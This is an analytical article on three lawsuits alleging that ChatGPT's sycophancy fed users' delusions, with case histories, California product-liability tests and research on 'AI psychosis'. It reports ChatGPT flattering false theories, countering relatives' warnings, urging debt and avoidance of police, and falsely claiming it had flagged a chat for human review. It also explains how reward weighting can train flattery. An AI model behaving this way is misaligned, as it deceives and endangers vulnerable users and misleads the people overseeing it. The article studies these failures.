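# The lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused delusions: Brooks, Irwin and Madden v. OpenAI

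## Spring 2025: changes to ChatGPT and what three users say followed

*Brooks v. OpenAI*, *Irwin v. OpenAI* and *Madden v. OpenAI* are three California lawsuits over ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022. The plaintiffs are Allan Brooks of Ontario, Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin and Hannah Madden of North Carolina. All three are living adults who say that conversations with ChatGPT in 2025 drew them into delusions. They are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn users of a known danger, and that the company broke California's unfair competition law.

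The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced the three suits on 6 November 2025, the day they were filed, as part of a group of seven. The other four concern people who died by suicide. Brooks and Madden filed in Los Angeles County and Irwin in San Francisco. In all seven suits, the plaintiffs blame GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, for harm in or after April 2025, according to their lawyers' petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The petition also lists wrongful death among Irwin's and Madden's claims, which must be a drafting error.

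Two organisations represent Brooks, Irwin and Madden. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm founded in 2021, applies product liability law to social media companies. The Tech Justice Law Project brings cases for people harmed by technology products. According to their petition in the Superior Court of California, the two filed the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company, Character.AI, in October 2024. In August 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project helped prepare the first such suit against OpenAI, over the death of a 16-year-old. The lawyers had therefore worked out much of their argument before they took on these cases.

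OpenAI called the seven cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people toward real-world support, according to The Star's *Lawsuits blame ChatGPT for suicides and harmful delusions* (2025).

### How user ratings can produce flattery

The complaints centre on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users whether or not they are right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* traces it to training models to win human approval. A model can learn to exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers, making the answers look better without improving them.

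OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains where in training this can happen. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and tune it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight engineers give each signal shapes the resulting model.

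An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user presents a muddled theory of numbers. A frank answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 70% of the weight and approval 30%, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.27. If accuracy carries only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.54 to 0.52, and training starts to favour flattery even though nobody intended to reward it.

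On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also concluded that the users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

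Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers told the company that the model "felt" slightly off. But its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI sided with those users and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company did not announce the change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

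OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. By then users were reporting that ChatGPT endorsed outright delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

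These dates are a problem for the plaintiffs. The withdrawn version was live for about five days in April, but Brooks's conversations about mathematics began in May and Irwin's use peaked in the second half of that month. Their lawyers reply that the "purported rollback" did not stop what was happening to either man. That commits them to claiming that the ordinary GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic too, which is more than OpenAI conceded. In the May post, OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, which helps the plaintiffs.

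### The memory feature

OpenAI also expanded ChatGPT's memory that month. The memory feature, which OpenAI had begun testing in February 2024, stored details from conversations for use in later ones. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying subscriber's past conversations as well as a list of saved memories. Free users received a lighter version from 3 June, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Users could switch the feature off, though the plaintiffs stress that OpenAI had turned it on by default.

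Irwin had paid for ChatGPT since March 2024, so he was among the first eligible for the wider version of its memory. Brooks became eligible when he subscribed in May. OpenAI said it had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The complaints define memory as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, but the plaintiffs' grievance is about stored personal details, which is a different phenomenon.

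### Allan Brooks

Brooks, 48, founded a recruiting business and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes, and occasionally to complain about life. He had no diagnosis of mental illness. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* in his case gives his account, with extracts from his chats. The account begins in May 2025, when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. ChatGPT answered correctly and offered a diagram. When Brooks then said that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

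Over the following days, Brooks and ChatGPT developed a theory that numbers are not fixed but "emerge" over time. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics", called the idea revolutionary and said its simulations had worked. Within a week it was recommending a paid subscription so that the two could collaborate "almost like lab partners", and Brooks paid. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy".

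ChatGPT then told Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private communications. He asked whether it was stuck in some kind of role play. At 2:56 a.m. on 13 May, ChatGPT replied that it was not, that he was not hallucinating, and that he had already cracked 1024-bit encryption keys. By his lawyers' count, he asked for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Those requests make it hard to argue that he only wanted a partner in a fantasy.

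The Tech Justice Law Project says Brooks used ChatGPT for more than 300 hours in 21 days, or a little over 14 hours a day. His lawyers do not explain how they counted the hours, and elsewhere they say only "over ten hours per day". By either figure, Brooks spent most of his waking hours with ChatGPT. His work suffered and he forgot to eat. When he wrote that he was obsessed from waking until sleep, ChatGPT praised "obsession in its purest and most sacred form".

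On 19 May Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother suspected mania. ChatGPT replied that Brooks was neither manic nor delusional, said his brother had not seen the whole process, and offered to help write a humbler version of the story for him. This exchange is more damaging than the early compliments because ChatGPT argued against a correct warning from someone close to Brooks.

Brooks alleges that by then, at ChatGPT's urging, he was also warning the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the US standards institute NIST, among others. ChatGPT helped to draft the emails and suggested that he add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile. When nobody answered, it told him that surveillance by at least one security agency was "now probable". "I became that sort of mad scientist phoning people like in the movies," he later told Michigan Public (2026).

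Brooks's delusion ended when he described his discoveries to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance of their being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". The complaint and a report by Michigan Public differ somewhat on the days before this. According to the complaint, the agencies' silence made Brooks more paranoid. According to Michigan Public, the silence first weakened his certainty, and Gemini's answer then ended it. Both accounts could be true of the same two weeks, but a defence lawyer would ask about the difference.

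Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which at first defended the theory and then conceded that it had reinforced a false narrative. He asked it to report itself to OpenAI. It answered that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and later that it had marked the session for human reviewers as a "high-severity incident". It had done neither. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, OpenAI later confirmed that users cannot trigger a human review by asking ChatGPT for one.

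The chatbot's confession is poor evidence that OpenAI knew what Brooks was going through, though his lawyers present it as a sign of that. ChatGPT generated the confession from the conversation, just as it had generated the imaginary report to the safety team. The company's own correspondence is stronger evidence. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support address and, after several emails, a support agent replied that his experience went "beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and pointed to "a critical failure in the safeguards".

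Brooks has said that the episode damaged his reputation, cost him money and alienated him from his family. He was on short-term disability leave when the suits were filed, according to Daily Citizen's *Seven New Lawsuits Against ChatGPT Parent Company Highlight Disturbing Trends*.

### Jacob Irwin

Irwin's story begins like Brooks's but later becomes a medical one. He is 30, is on the autism spectrum and had worked in cybersecurity for six years. His five-year relationship ended in December 2024. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* in his case, his use of ChatGPT did not change at first, and he sent it 10 to 20 messages a day, all about work, until the end of March 2025. Elsewhere in the complaint, the figure for normal use is five. In April he began to discuss quantum physics and string theory with ChatGPT, and the conversations spread to his feelings and his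 life. He came to call it his "AI brother".

The result was "ChronoDrive", Irwin's supposed method of travelling faster than light. ChatGPT told him that his paper held up "shockingly well" and ranked the idea among the most robust of its kind ever proposed. Irwin sketched a ten-year plan to use the technology to restore his sick grandfather to health, and ChatGPT helped him map it out, with recovery due between 2035 and 2037. When he said that a talk with his mother had grounded him, ChatGPT replied that she had looked at him as if he "were still 12".

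The complaint quotes a memory ChatGPT saved about Irwin, which recorded a "severe emotional low" after his separation and noted that he had gone on inventing "during deep depression". His lawyers use it to argue that ChatGPT had a record of his fragility and exploited it. OpenAI could cite the same words as a sign that he was unwell before the delusions began, although the lawyers state that he had no earlier psychiatric incidents. The saved note also seems at odds with OpenAI's statement, when it introduced memory, that it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from storing sensitive details such as health information unless a user asked it to. The complaint does not make clear whether Irwin asked.

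On 18 May Irwin told his mother, Dawn Gajdosik, that he had made a revolutionary discovery. He sent 467 messages that day and the next, and had not slept for days. On 21 and 22 May he sent 1,460 messages in 48 hours, an average of one every two minutes. He published his paper on 24 May, his thirtieth birthday, and his family noticed him pacing and talking to himself at the party. Two days later his mother took him to an emergency room. He agreed to enter a psychiatric unit at the Mayo Clinic "for mania/psychosis", but left within a day against medical advice.

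On the drive home he tried to open the door of the moving car, and relatives had to hold him back. He spoke of having "a million Hiroshima bombs in his belly", and during an argument he squeezed his mother tightly around the neck while hugging her. On 28 May he returned to hospital, this time under an involuntary commitment.

The Tech Justice Law Project gives the total time in hospital as 63 days. The stays that it dates add up to less:

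| Stay in 2025 | Nights | Days, counting first and last |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 May | 1 | 2 |
| 28 May – 12 June | 15 | 16 |
| 28 June – 3 July | 5 | 6 |
| 25 July – 26 August | 32 | 33 |
| Total | 53 | 57 |

The gap of six to ten days may come from a miscount or from a stay that the lawyers left out. Either way, the man spent more than half of that summer in psychiatric care.

On 18 June, between the second and third stays, a psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". Brief psychotic disorder is a standard diagnosis for psychotic symptoms that last at least a day and less than a month. The attribution to AI is unusual, and is probably the most valuable statement in the complaint, because a doctor recorded it months before anyone sued. But the psychiatrist wrote "likely", and two more admissions followed, so the diagnosis cannot cover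 the whole course of the illness.

Irwin returned to ChatGPT on 26 July, and it greeted him as "you glorious maniac". According to the complaint, he had re-entered inpatient treatment the day before, but his lawyers do not explain how he got online. They also say ChatGPT validated his delusions at least 1,298 times between May and August, but do not describe how they counted. His mother later obtained the transcripts and asked ChatGPT to assess its own conduct. It listed six failures, including missing signs that he needed mental health support. As evidence, this assessment has the same weakness as ChatGPT's confession to Brooks.

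Gajdosik wrote to OpenAI in July asking for help with the cost of her son's recovery. She alleges that six weeks of talks followed, in which the company was mainly interested in studying his case to improve its models. Irwin lost his home, and Tech Justice Law reports that he still relies on extensive therapy. In an ABC News interview that Good Morning America carried, he said that during the delusion he felt like "the one person in the world that can stop a catastrophe". OpenAI said in the same report that its latest update to ChatGPT had cut undesirable responses in such situations by 65 to 80%.

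### Hannah Madden

Madden, 32, was an account manager at a technology company and started using ChatGPT for work in 2024. By June 2025 she was asking it about spirituality in her free time, according to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025). Her lawyers say the manipulation took place "throughout 2025", which is hard to reconcile with a June start. If the June date is right, these conversations began more than a month after OpenAI withdrew the April update, and the timing is a bigger problem for her case than for the two men's.

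Madden's delusions were religious and did not involve mathematics or physics. She saw a "squiggle shape" in her eye, a common experience, and ChatGPT interpreted it as her "third eye opening", according to the article *ChatGPT told them they were special*. It then delivered messages in the voice of divine beings. In Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, her lawyers allege that ChatGPT convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human.

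ChatGPT also allegedly pushed Madden to quit her job, then encouraged her to overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards, promising that "divine forces" would wipe out the debt. She followed the advice. Creative Collaboration quotes her complaint, in which ChatGPT tells her, "You're not in deficit. You're in realignment." Brooks paid for a subscription and neglected his work, but he describes nothing comparable. A jury might more easily see the harm in telling someone to run up debt than in praising a bad theory.

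Police eventually came to Madden's home. ChatGPT advised her to refuse their help, to "hold your boundaries with love but without apology", and offered to join her in visualising a protective field to keep them away. Other people had noticed that something was wrong, as Brooks's brother and Irwin's mother had, and ChatGPT's replies gave Madden reasons to discount them. She was later involuntarily committed to psychiatric care and came out deep in debt.

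Madden's lawyers describe her earlier life as "stable, enjoyable, and self-sufficient", and California Insider's *Suicides and Delusions* reports the allegation that none of the three survivors had any history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law does not give the dates of her commitment, a diagnosis or the number of her messages. Her case therefore depends more than Irwin's on records that her lawyers have not yet made public.

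## November 2025: the claim that sycophancy is a design defect

Brooks's lawyers make five legal claims in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc.* The first two are for strict liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. One concerns ChatGPT's design and the other OpenAI's failure to warn. The third and fourth repeat these two allegations under negligence, and the fifth is for unfair competition.

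The jury examines ChatGPT itself when deciding strict liability and OpenAI's conduct when deciding negligence. Under *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2003), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, jurors weigh what a company knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. Evidence that OpenAI rushed its testing therefore matters more to the negligence claims than to the others.

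The warning claims cover dangers that OpenAI knew of or could have known of. Brooks's lawyers argue that adequate warnings would have introduced "necessary skepticism". OpenAI can argue that a printed warning would have failed too, because Brooks was already sceptical and ChatGPT's replies overcame his doubts each time he raised them. His lawyers could reply that a notice from OpenAI itself, stating that ChatGPT cannot verify its own claims, would have carried more authority than the chatbot's reassurances. Brooks did respond to contradiction from outside ChatGPT. Gemini's answer stunned him, and he broke free of the delusion after asking Gemini and other products for more feedback.

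The unfair competition claim includes an allegation that OpenAI practised psychology without a licence. California restricts the use of psychological methods to help people change "maladaptive" feelings and behaviour. Brooks's lawyers say ChatGPT did this through open-ended prompting and "clinical empathy". The allegation fits Brooks awkwardly, since he wanted to discuss numbers, not get treatment. His lawyers also assert that "every therapist, teacher, and human being" would face prosecution for the same conduct, which is wrong, because flattering a friend's bad theory is not a crime. The unfair competition claim is still useful because it rests on Brooks's subscription fees, which are a definite financial loss, and gives the court a basis for ordering changes to ChatGPT.

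### California's two tests for a defective design

The California Supreme Court set out two tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can win on either. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The plaintiff carries the burden of proof. Following the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), Brooks would have to prove that:

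1. OpenAI made, distributed or sold ChatGPT;
2. ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected, in a use or misuse that OpenAI could reasonably foresee;
3. he suffered harm; and
4. ChatGPT's failure to perform safely was a substantial factor in that harm.

The first step is easy if the court treats ChatGPT as a product. On the second, Brooks's lawyers say a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to win a user's trust and then give "detailed false instructions regarding finances" during a mental health crisis. That describes Madden's experience better than Brooks's. They could have argued that a reasonable consumer who asks ChatGPT outright whether it is role-playing would not expect it to reply that he has cracked encryption keys.

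OpenAI might argue that using ChatGPT for 14 hours a day is misuse. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, it would then have to prove that it could not have foreseen such use. That would be difficult, because ChatGPT had urged Brooks to subscribe so that they could work together more.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who spent four years at OpenAI, found ChatGPT's promises to report itself so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained that ability, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). His reaction is some evidence of what an ordinary user could be expected to see through.

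A judge might not let the jury apply this test. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved it for cases in which users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design was unsafe. In *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), an airbag case that reached the California Court of Appeal, the trial judge refused to put the test to the jury.

A newer decision, from the California Court of Appeal in 2026, is worse for Brooks. Mallory Harcourt's toddler climbed into her four-day-old Tesla, started it and hit her with it. Her case relied only on consumer expectations, and the court upheld the trial judge's decision to end it before the jury could consider it. According to Notice Registry, the court reasoned that ordinary consumers lacked the experience to form minimum expectations about such an unusual misuse or about Tesla's novel safety systems.

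ChatGPT is also novel, and few people know how it behaves after 200 hours of conversation. But hundreds of millions of people use it every week, and Brooks's questions about his own sanity were not technical. His lawyers have at least avoided Harcourt's mistake by pleading both tests.

Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Brooks would first have to prove that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in harming him. The burden would then shift to OpenAI to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, and the cost and drawbacks of that design. Despite the shift in the burden, Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* describes this test as the harder one for a plaintiff.

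The result would depend largely on which benefits the jury counted. OpenAI would want it to count everything ChatGPT does, from writing code to explaining pi. Brooks would want it to count only the benefits of the features he challenges, and there are few obvious benefits to ChatGPT falsely telling a user that he has broken the world's encryption.

### The alleged defects and the safer designs

Brooks's lawyers allege several defects that worked together. They say ChatGPT sycophantically validated his theory and used its memory feature to carry his interests from one conversation into the next. Its human-like manner, with phrases such as "I understand", encouraged him to treat it as a confidant. It kept offering to do more, beginning with a diagram of pi, and no automatic stop ended the conversation. The lawyers also allege "conflicting programming directives" but never identify two that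 conflict.

Some of these features are hard to separate from what makes ChatGPT useful. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, and offering a diagram of pi is good teaching. The lawyers also say that OpenAI designed the features to maximise engagement. OpenAI has said that it trained the April update partly on users' approval and looked at "usage patterns" when it tested new versions on small groups of users. Neither practice proves that the company set out to lengthen conversations, though internal documents might show that it did.

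The lawyers say a safer design would have consistent safety rules, refuse "delusional roleplay" and impose "hard stops" on conversations involving delusions. Nolan reports milder proposals from Adler, who wants OpenAI to use the safety tools it has, staff its support teams properly and nudge users to end long chats and start new ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so starting a new chat might help, with little downside.

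Brooks's lawyers argue that hard stops were feasible by pointing to how ChatGPT handles copyright. When a user asks for the full text of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, ChatGPT refuses. The lawyers say it also stops the conversation, but in the reply they quote, ChatGPT only declines that one request.

A more serious weakness of the copyright comparison is that delusions are harder to detect than requests for song lyrics. A user who wants a lyric usually names the song, so ChatGPT can recognise the request from a single message. A delusion can form over weeks of individually harmless messages, and detecting it requires determining both that a belief is false and that the user sincerely holds it. A novelist, a devout believer or a mathematician with an odd but sound idea could have similar conversations. The copyright example shows that OpenAI can train ChatGPT to refuse requests, but it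 is poor evidence that ChatGPT could have recognised when to refuse.

Other chatbots are a better comparison. Gemini gave Brooks a sound answer about his theory, but without weeks of earlier conversation with him. When researchers later simulated a delusional user, Gemini was among the chatbots that encouraged the delusions, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. A newer ChatGPT model and Anthropic's Claude slowed the delusions down. OpenAI evidently could build a safer ChatGPT, but Brooks's lawyers would still need to show that it could have done so by May 2025.

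*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes that a second model read the whole conversation at every turn and check it repeatedly for signs that the user is forming a one-sided relationship with the chatbot. This addresses the problem that messages can look harmless individually, but the repeated checks would add computation to every reply. The paper is also a small feasibility study of attachment, not delusion.

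### Adler's analysis of the Brooks chats

Adler provided the most specific evidence that OpenAI could have spotted the problem. With Brooks's permission, he analysed more than a million words of the chats and published the results on 2 October 2025. The lawyers' footnote dates their source to October 2024, apparently by mistake, since that is seven months before Brooks asked about pi.

Adler ran classifiers, programs that label text automatically, on ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI had built them with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released them for anyone to use, according to Futurism. The lawyers reproduce his results for one conversation, "Chronoarithmic Time Travel", which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT:

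| Behaviour | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---|
| Affirming the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations, so these figures do not describe all 300 hours. The lawyers do not compare them with rates in ordinary chats, and someone planning a birthday party might also get constant positivity. The classifiers measure tone and do not establish whether the idea that ChatGPT agreed with was false.

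Even so, the results suggest that OpenAI could have measured the behaviour. Adler told Nolan that the company had suitable classifiers but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that OpenAI had not committed to using them in practice. Brooks's lawyers write that "OpenAI's tooling flagged" the messages. Adler ran the tools himself months afterwards, so this wording does not mean that the company received an alert in May.

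Adler also criticised OpenAI's support staff for sending Brooks mostly generic replies, with advice about personalisation settings, and for not passing his case to the safety team. Brooks wrote to them after he had begun to break free of the delusion, so a better reply could not have prevented it, but might have shortened the aftermath. OpenAI told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since strengthened safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

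### The testing of GPT-4o and the question of which version

Brooks's lawyers trace the defects to GPT-4o's launch on 13 May 2024. They allege that Altman brought the date forward to beat a Google event by one day and overruled staff who wanted more time, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into one week. They quote an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." They cite only unnamed "reports" for the one-week figure.

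Even if all this is true, it happened a year before Brooks's crisis. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, so Brooks was not using the version staff tested that week. The team that complained of a "squeezed" process evaluates catastrophic risks, and it might not have looked for flattery even with more time.

The lawyers also criticize how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. They infer from the system card for GPT-5, a safety report that OpenAI published in August 2025, that the company had tested GPT-4o with single prompts, recording its answer to one harmful question at a time. GPT-4o scored 100% on one self-harm category that way, whereas OpenAI tested GPT-5 in conversations with several exchanges. The criticism has force, because a single-prompt test cannot catch a delusion that grows over three weeks. But a report on GPT-5 is indirect evidence of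 how OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024. The lawyers concede that it only "suggests" single-prompt testing, yet they accuse OpenAI of having "actively concealed" the danger.

OpenAI's own explanation of the April update is stronger evidence. The company wrote that the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI made this admission in the month of Brooks's crisis, and it concerns the fault he alleges. Adler also concluded, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests".

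It is less clear which version was defective. Brooks's crisis came after OpenAI restored a version with what it called "more balanced" responses, so the company's admissions about the April update do not automatically apply to the version he used. Adler's figures help Brooks because they come from chats after the rollback. Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter who investigated the case, said on the podcast Galaxy Brain that OpenAI knew the restored version was too sycophantic and left it in place. Internal documents confirming this would help Brooks more than any evidence about the withdrawn update.

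Brooks's lawyers allege, in the standard wording of product cases, that GPT-4o was defective when it left OpenAI's "exclusive control" and that it reached Brooks unchanged. That wording fits a product like a power drill, which leaves its maker's control when it is sold, but ChatGPT runs on computers under OpenAI's control, and the company can change it overnight, as it did on 27 April. Brooks will probably need OpenAI's records to show which version he was using on a given day.

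### What a living plaintiff must prove

The families in the other four suits must prove that ChatGPT caused a death, but they don't have to establish that a death is a serious injury. Brooks, Irwin and Madden survived, so they must show that the law awards damages for the kind of harm they suffered.

In negligence and product liability cases, California courts generally do not award damages for financial loss unless a person was injured or other property was damaged. They sometimes compensate serious emotional distress on its own, for example when the defendant owed a duty directly to the plaintiff. Brooks's lawyers describe his losses as "financial, reputational, and emotional". They plead no diagnosis or hospital stay, and his lost sleep and missed meals are minor physical harms. Records from his disability leave might strengthen the claim.

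OpenAI could argue that Brooks shares the blame for the damage to his reputation, because he sent the warnings to security agencies himself. However, ChatGPT encouraged him and helped write the emails.

Irwin is in a much better position than Brooks because he has hospital stays and a psychiatrist's diagnosis. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* also cites bad reactions to medication. A psychosis that requires inpatient care produces records and bills, and a court could more easily treat it as a personal injury. If the court takes a narrow view of harm, Irwin's claims might survive where Brooks's fail, even though the two men make nearly the same allegations about ChatGPT.

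Brooks's lawyers have also weakened his position by leaving text from another case, evidently Madden's, in his amended complaint. It names the plaintiff as "Allan Madden" in the request for relief and attributes "loss of her job and apartment" to the defects. The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT told Brooks to avoid the police and take on debt, and they refer to a "fatal injury". They can correct these errors, but several are in the paragraphs that should explain what ChatGPT did to Brooks.

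### The orders Brooks wants from the court

Besides damages, Brooks wants an injunction, a court order that would change ChatGPT for everyone. The likely costs to users vary a good deal:

| Measure sought | Likely cost to users |
|---|---|
| Design changes to reduce psychological dependency | Less warmth or continuity, depending on changes the lawyers do not specify |
| Reports to emergency contacts about suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs | A serious loss of privacy, and a reason not to confide in ChatGPT |
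| A ban on false and misleading advice | More refusals and hedging, since no chatbot is always right |
| Prominent warnings about dependency | Minor irritation |
| No marketing as a productivity tool without safety disclosures | Almost none |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Some privacy, if the monitor reads chats |
| Yearly disclosure of internal safety tests | Almost none |
| Deletion of models and data built from chats that lacked safeguards | Possible loss of models people rely on |
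| Auditable records of where training data came from | Some privacy, if the records identify users |

The list omits hard stops, which is odd because the lawyers present them as the obvious safer design. A judge could include them under the first measure. Users might resist even modest changes like these. After OpenAI replaced older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman noted how attached some people were to particular models and called the sudden withdrawal a mistake.

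Reporting to emergency contacts is the most intrusive proposal, and it would operate on a very large scale. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. If a detector found all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other users, it would still generate about 800,000 mistaken reports a week, more than the number of correct ones, and some would reveal a user's religion or unfinished novel to relatives.

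The benefit would also vary by case. Brooks's brother already suspected mania, so he would have learned little from a report. Irwin's family did not know the reason for his odd behaviour, and he might have seen a doctor sooner if they had been alerted a few days before his birthday party.

Audits and published test results would burden users far less. One reason to want them, which Santa Clara University quotes from Adler, is that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that "reflect[s] positively upon the company". An outside monitor could check, for instance, whether OpenAI had connected its classifiers to anything.

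## What research shows about chatbots and delusions

To win, Brooks, Irwin and Madden must prove both that ChatGPT had a design defect and that it helped to cause their breakdowns. When they sued, they had little research to cite on causation. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists only seven articles on "AI psychosis", six of them conceptual. The more useful studies came out in 2026.

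In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, partly because the conversations seem so real, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots. Users and their relatives have written to him about it ever since, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

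By summer 2025 journalists were calling the phenomenon "AI psychosis". Papers in medical journals have since used the term, but with different meanings. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use it for cases in which delusional thinking accompanies intensive chatbot use. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, counted only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Brooks alleges no diagnosis in his lawsuit, so they would not have counted him.

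### The diagnoses and the plaintiffs' label

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thought. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which defines delusions as fixed beliefs "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Mania is a period of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and high energy, often with little sleep, and it can occur with or without delusions. Delusional disorder is a diagnosis for people who have had delusions for at least a month but few other psychotic symptoms.

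Brooks's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project call "AI psychosis" a non-clinical term. They prefer "AI-related delusional disorder", which they consider more accurate because the patients have delusions after intense use of AI. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) avoid "psychosis" for a similar reason and use "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

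The lawyers' label sounds like a diagnosis, but neither the DSM-5 nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11 contains it. It also fits the known patients badly. None of the 28 people whom Bergson and colleagues classed as having "AI psychosis" had delusional disorder as a main diagnosis, and Irwin's psychiatrist diagnosed brief psychotic disorder.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A chatbot linked to a person's delusions could have caused a first episode in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsened an illness already under way, or only supplied the theme of a delusion that would have developed anyway.

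To prove that chatbots cause first episodes, researchers would have to follow similar people who do and do not use them heavily, and count how many in each group fall ill. They would also need to know that the heavy use came before the symptoms, because a person who is becoming manic and can't sleep may well stay up talking to a chatbot. Evidence that chatbots worsen an existing illness is easier to get, because a patient's records might show symptoms growing with use and easing when it stops.

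The claim about themes is certainly true of some patients, and testing it requires only a record of what they believe. Psychiatrists described delusions about an "influencing machine" with invisible wires in 1919, and later patients believed they were receiving messages from radios and televisions. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, place chatbots in this tradition, but add that a fluent, responsive system can seem more personal or authoritative than earlier technologies. Unlike a television, a chatbot can tell a user that he has cracked 1024-bit encryption.

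### What doctors have recorded

The best study of patients comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Bergson and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, looking for words related to AI. Two raters then read the notes of the matching patients who had a psychotic disorder. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis and 17 who had used chatbots harmlessly, for instance to find recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, so a delusion about AI is not by itself a sign that a chatbot was involved.

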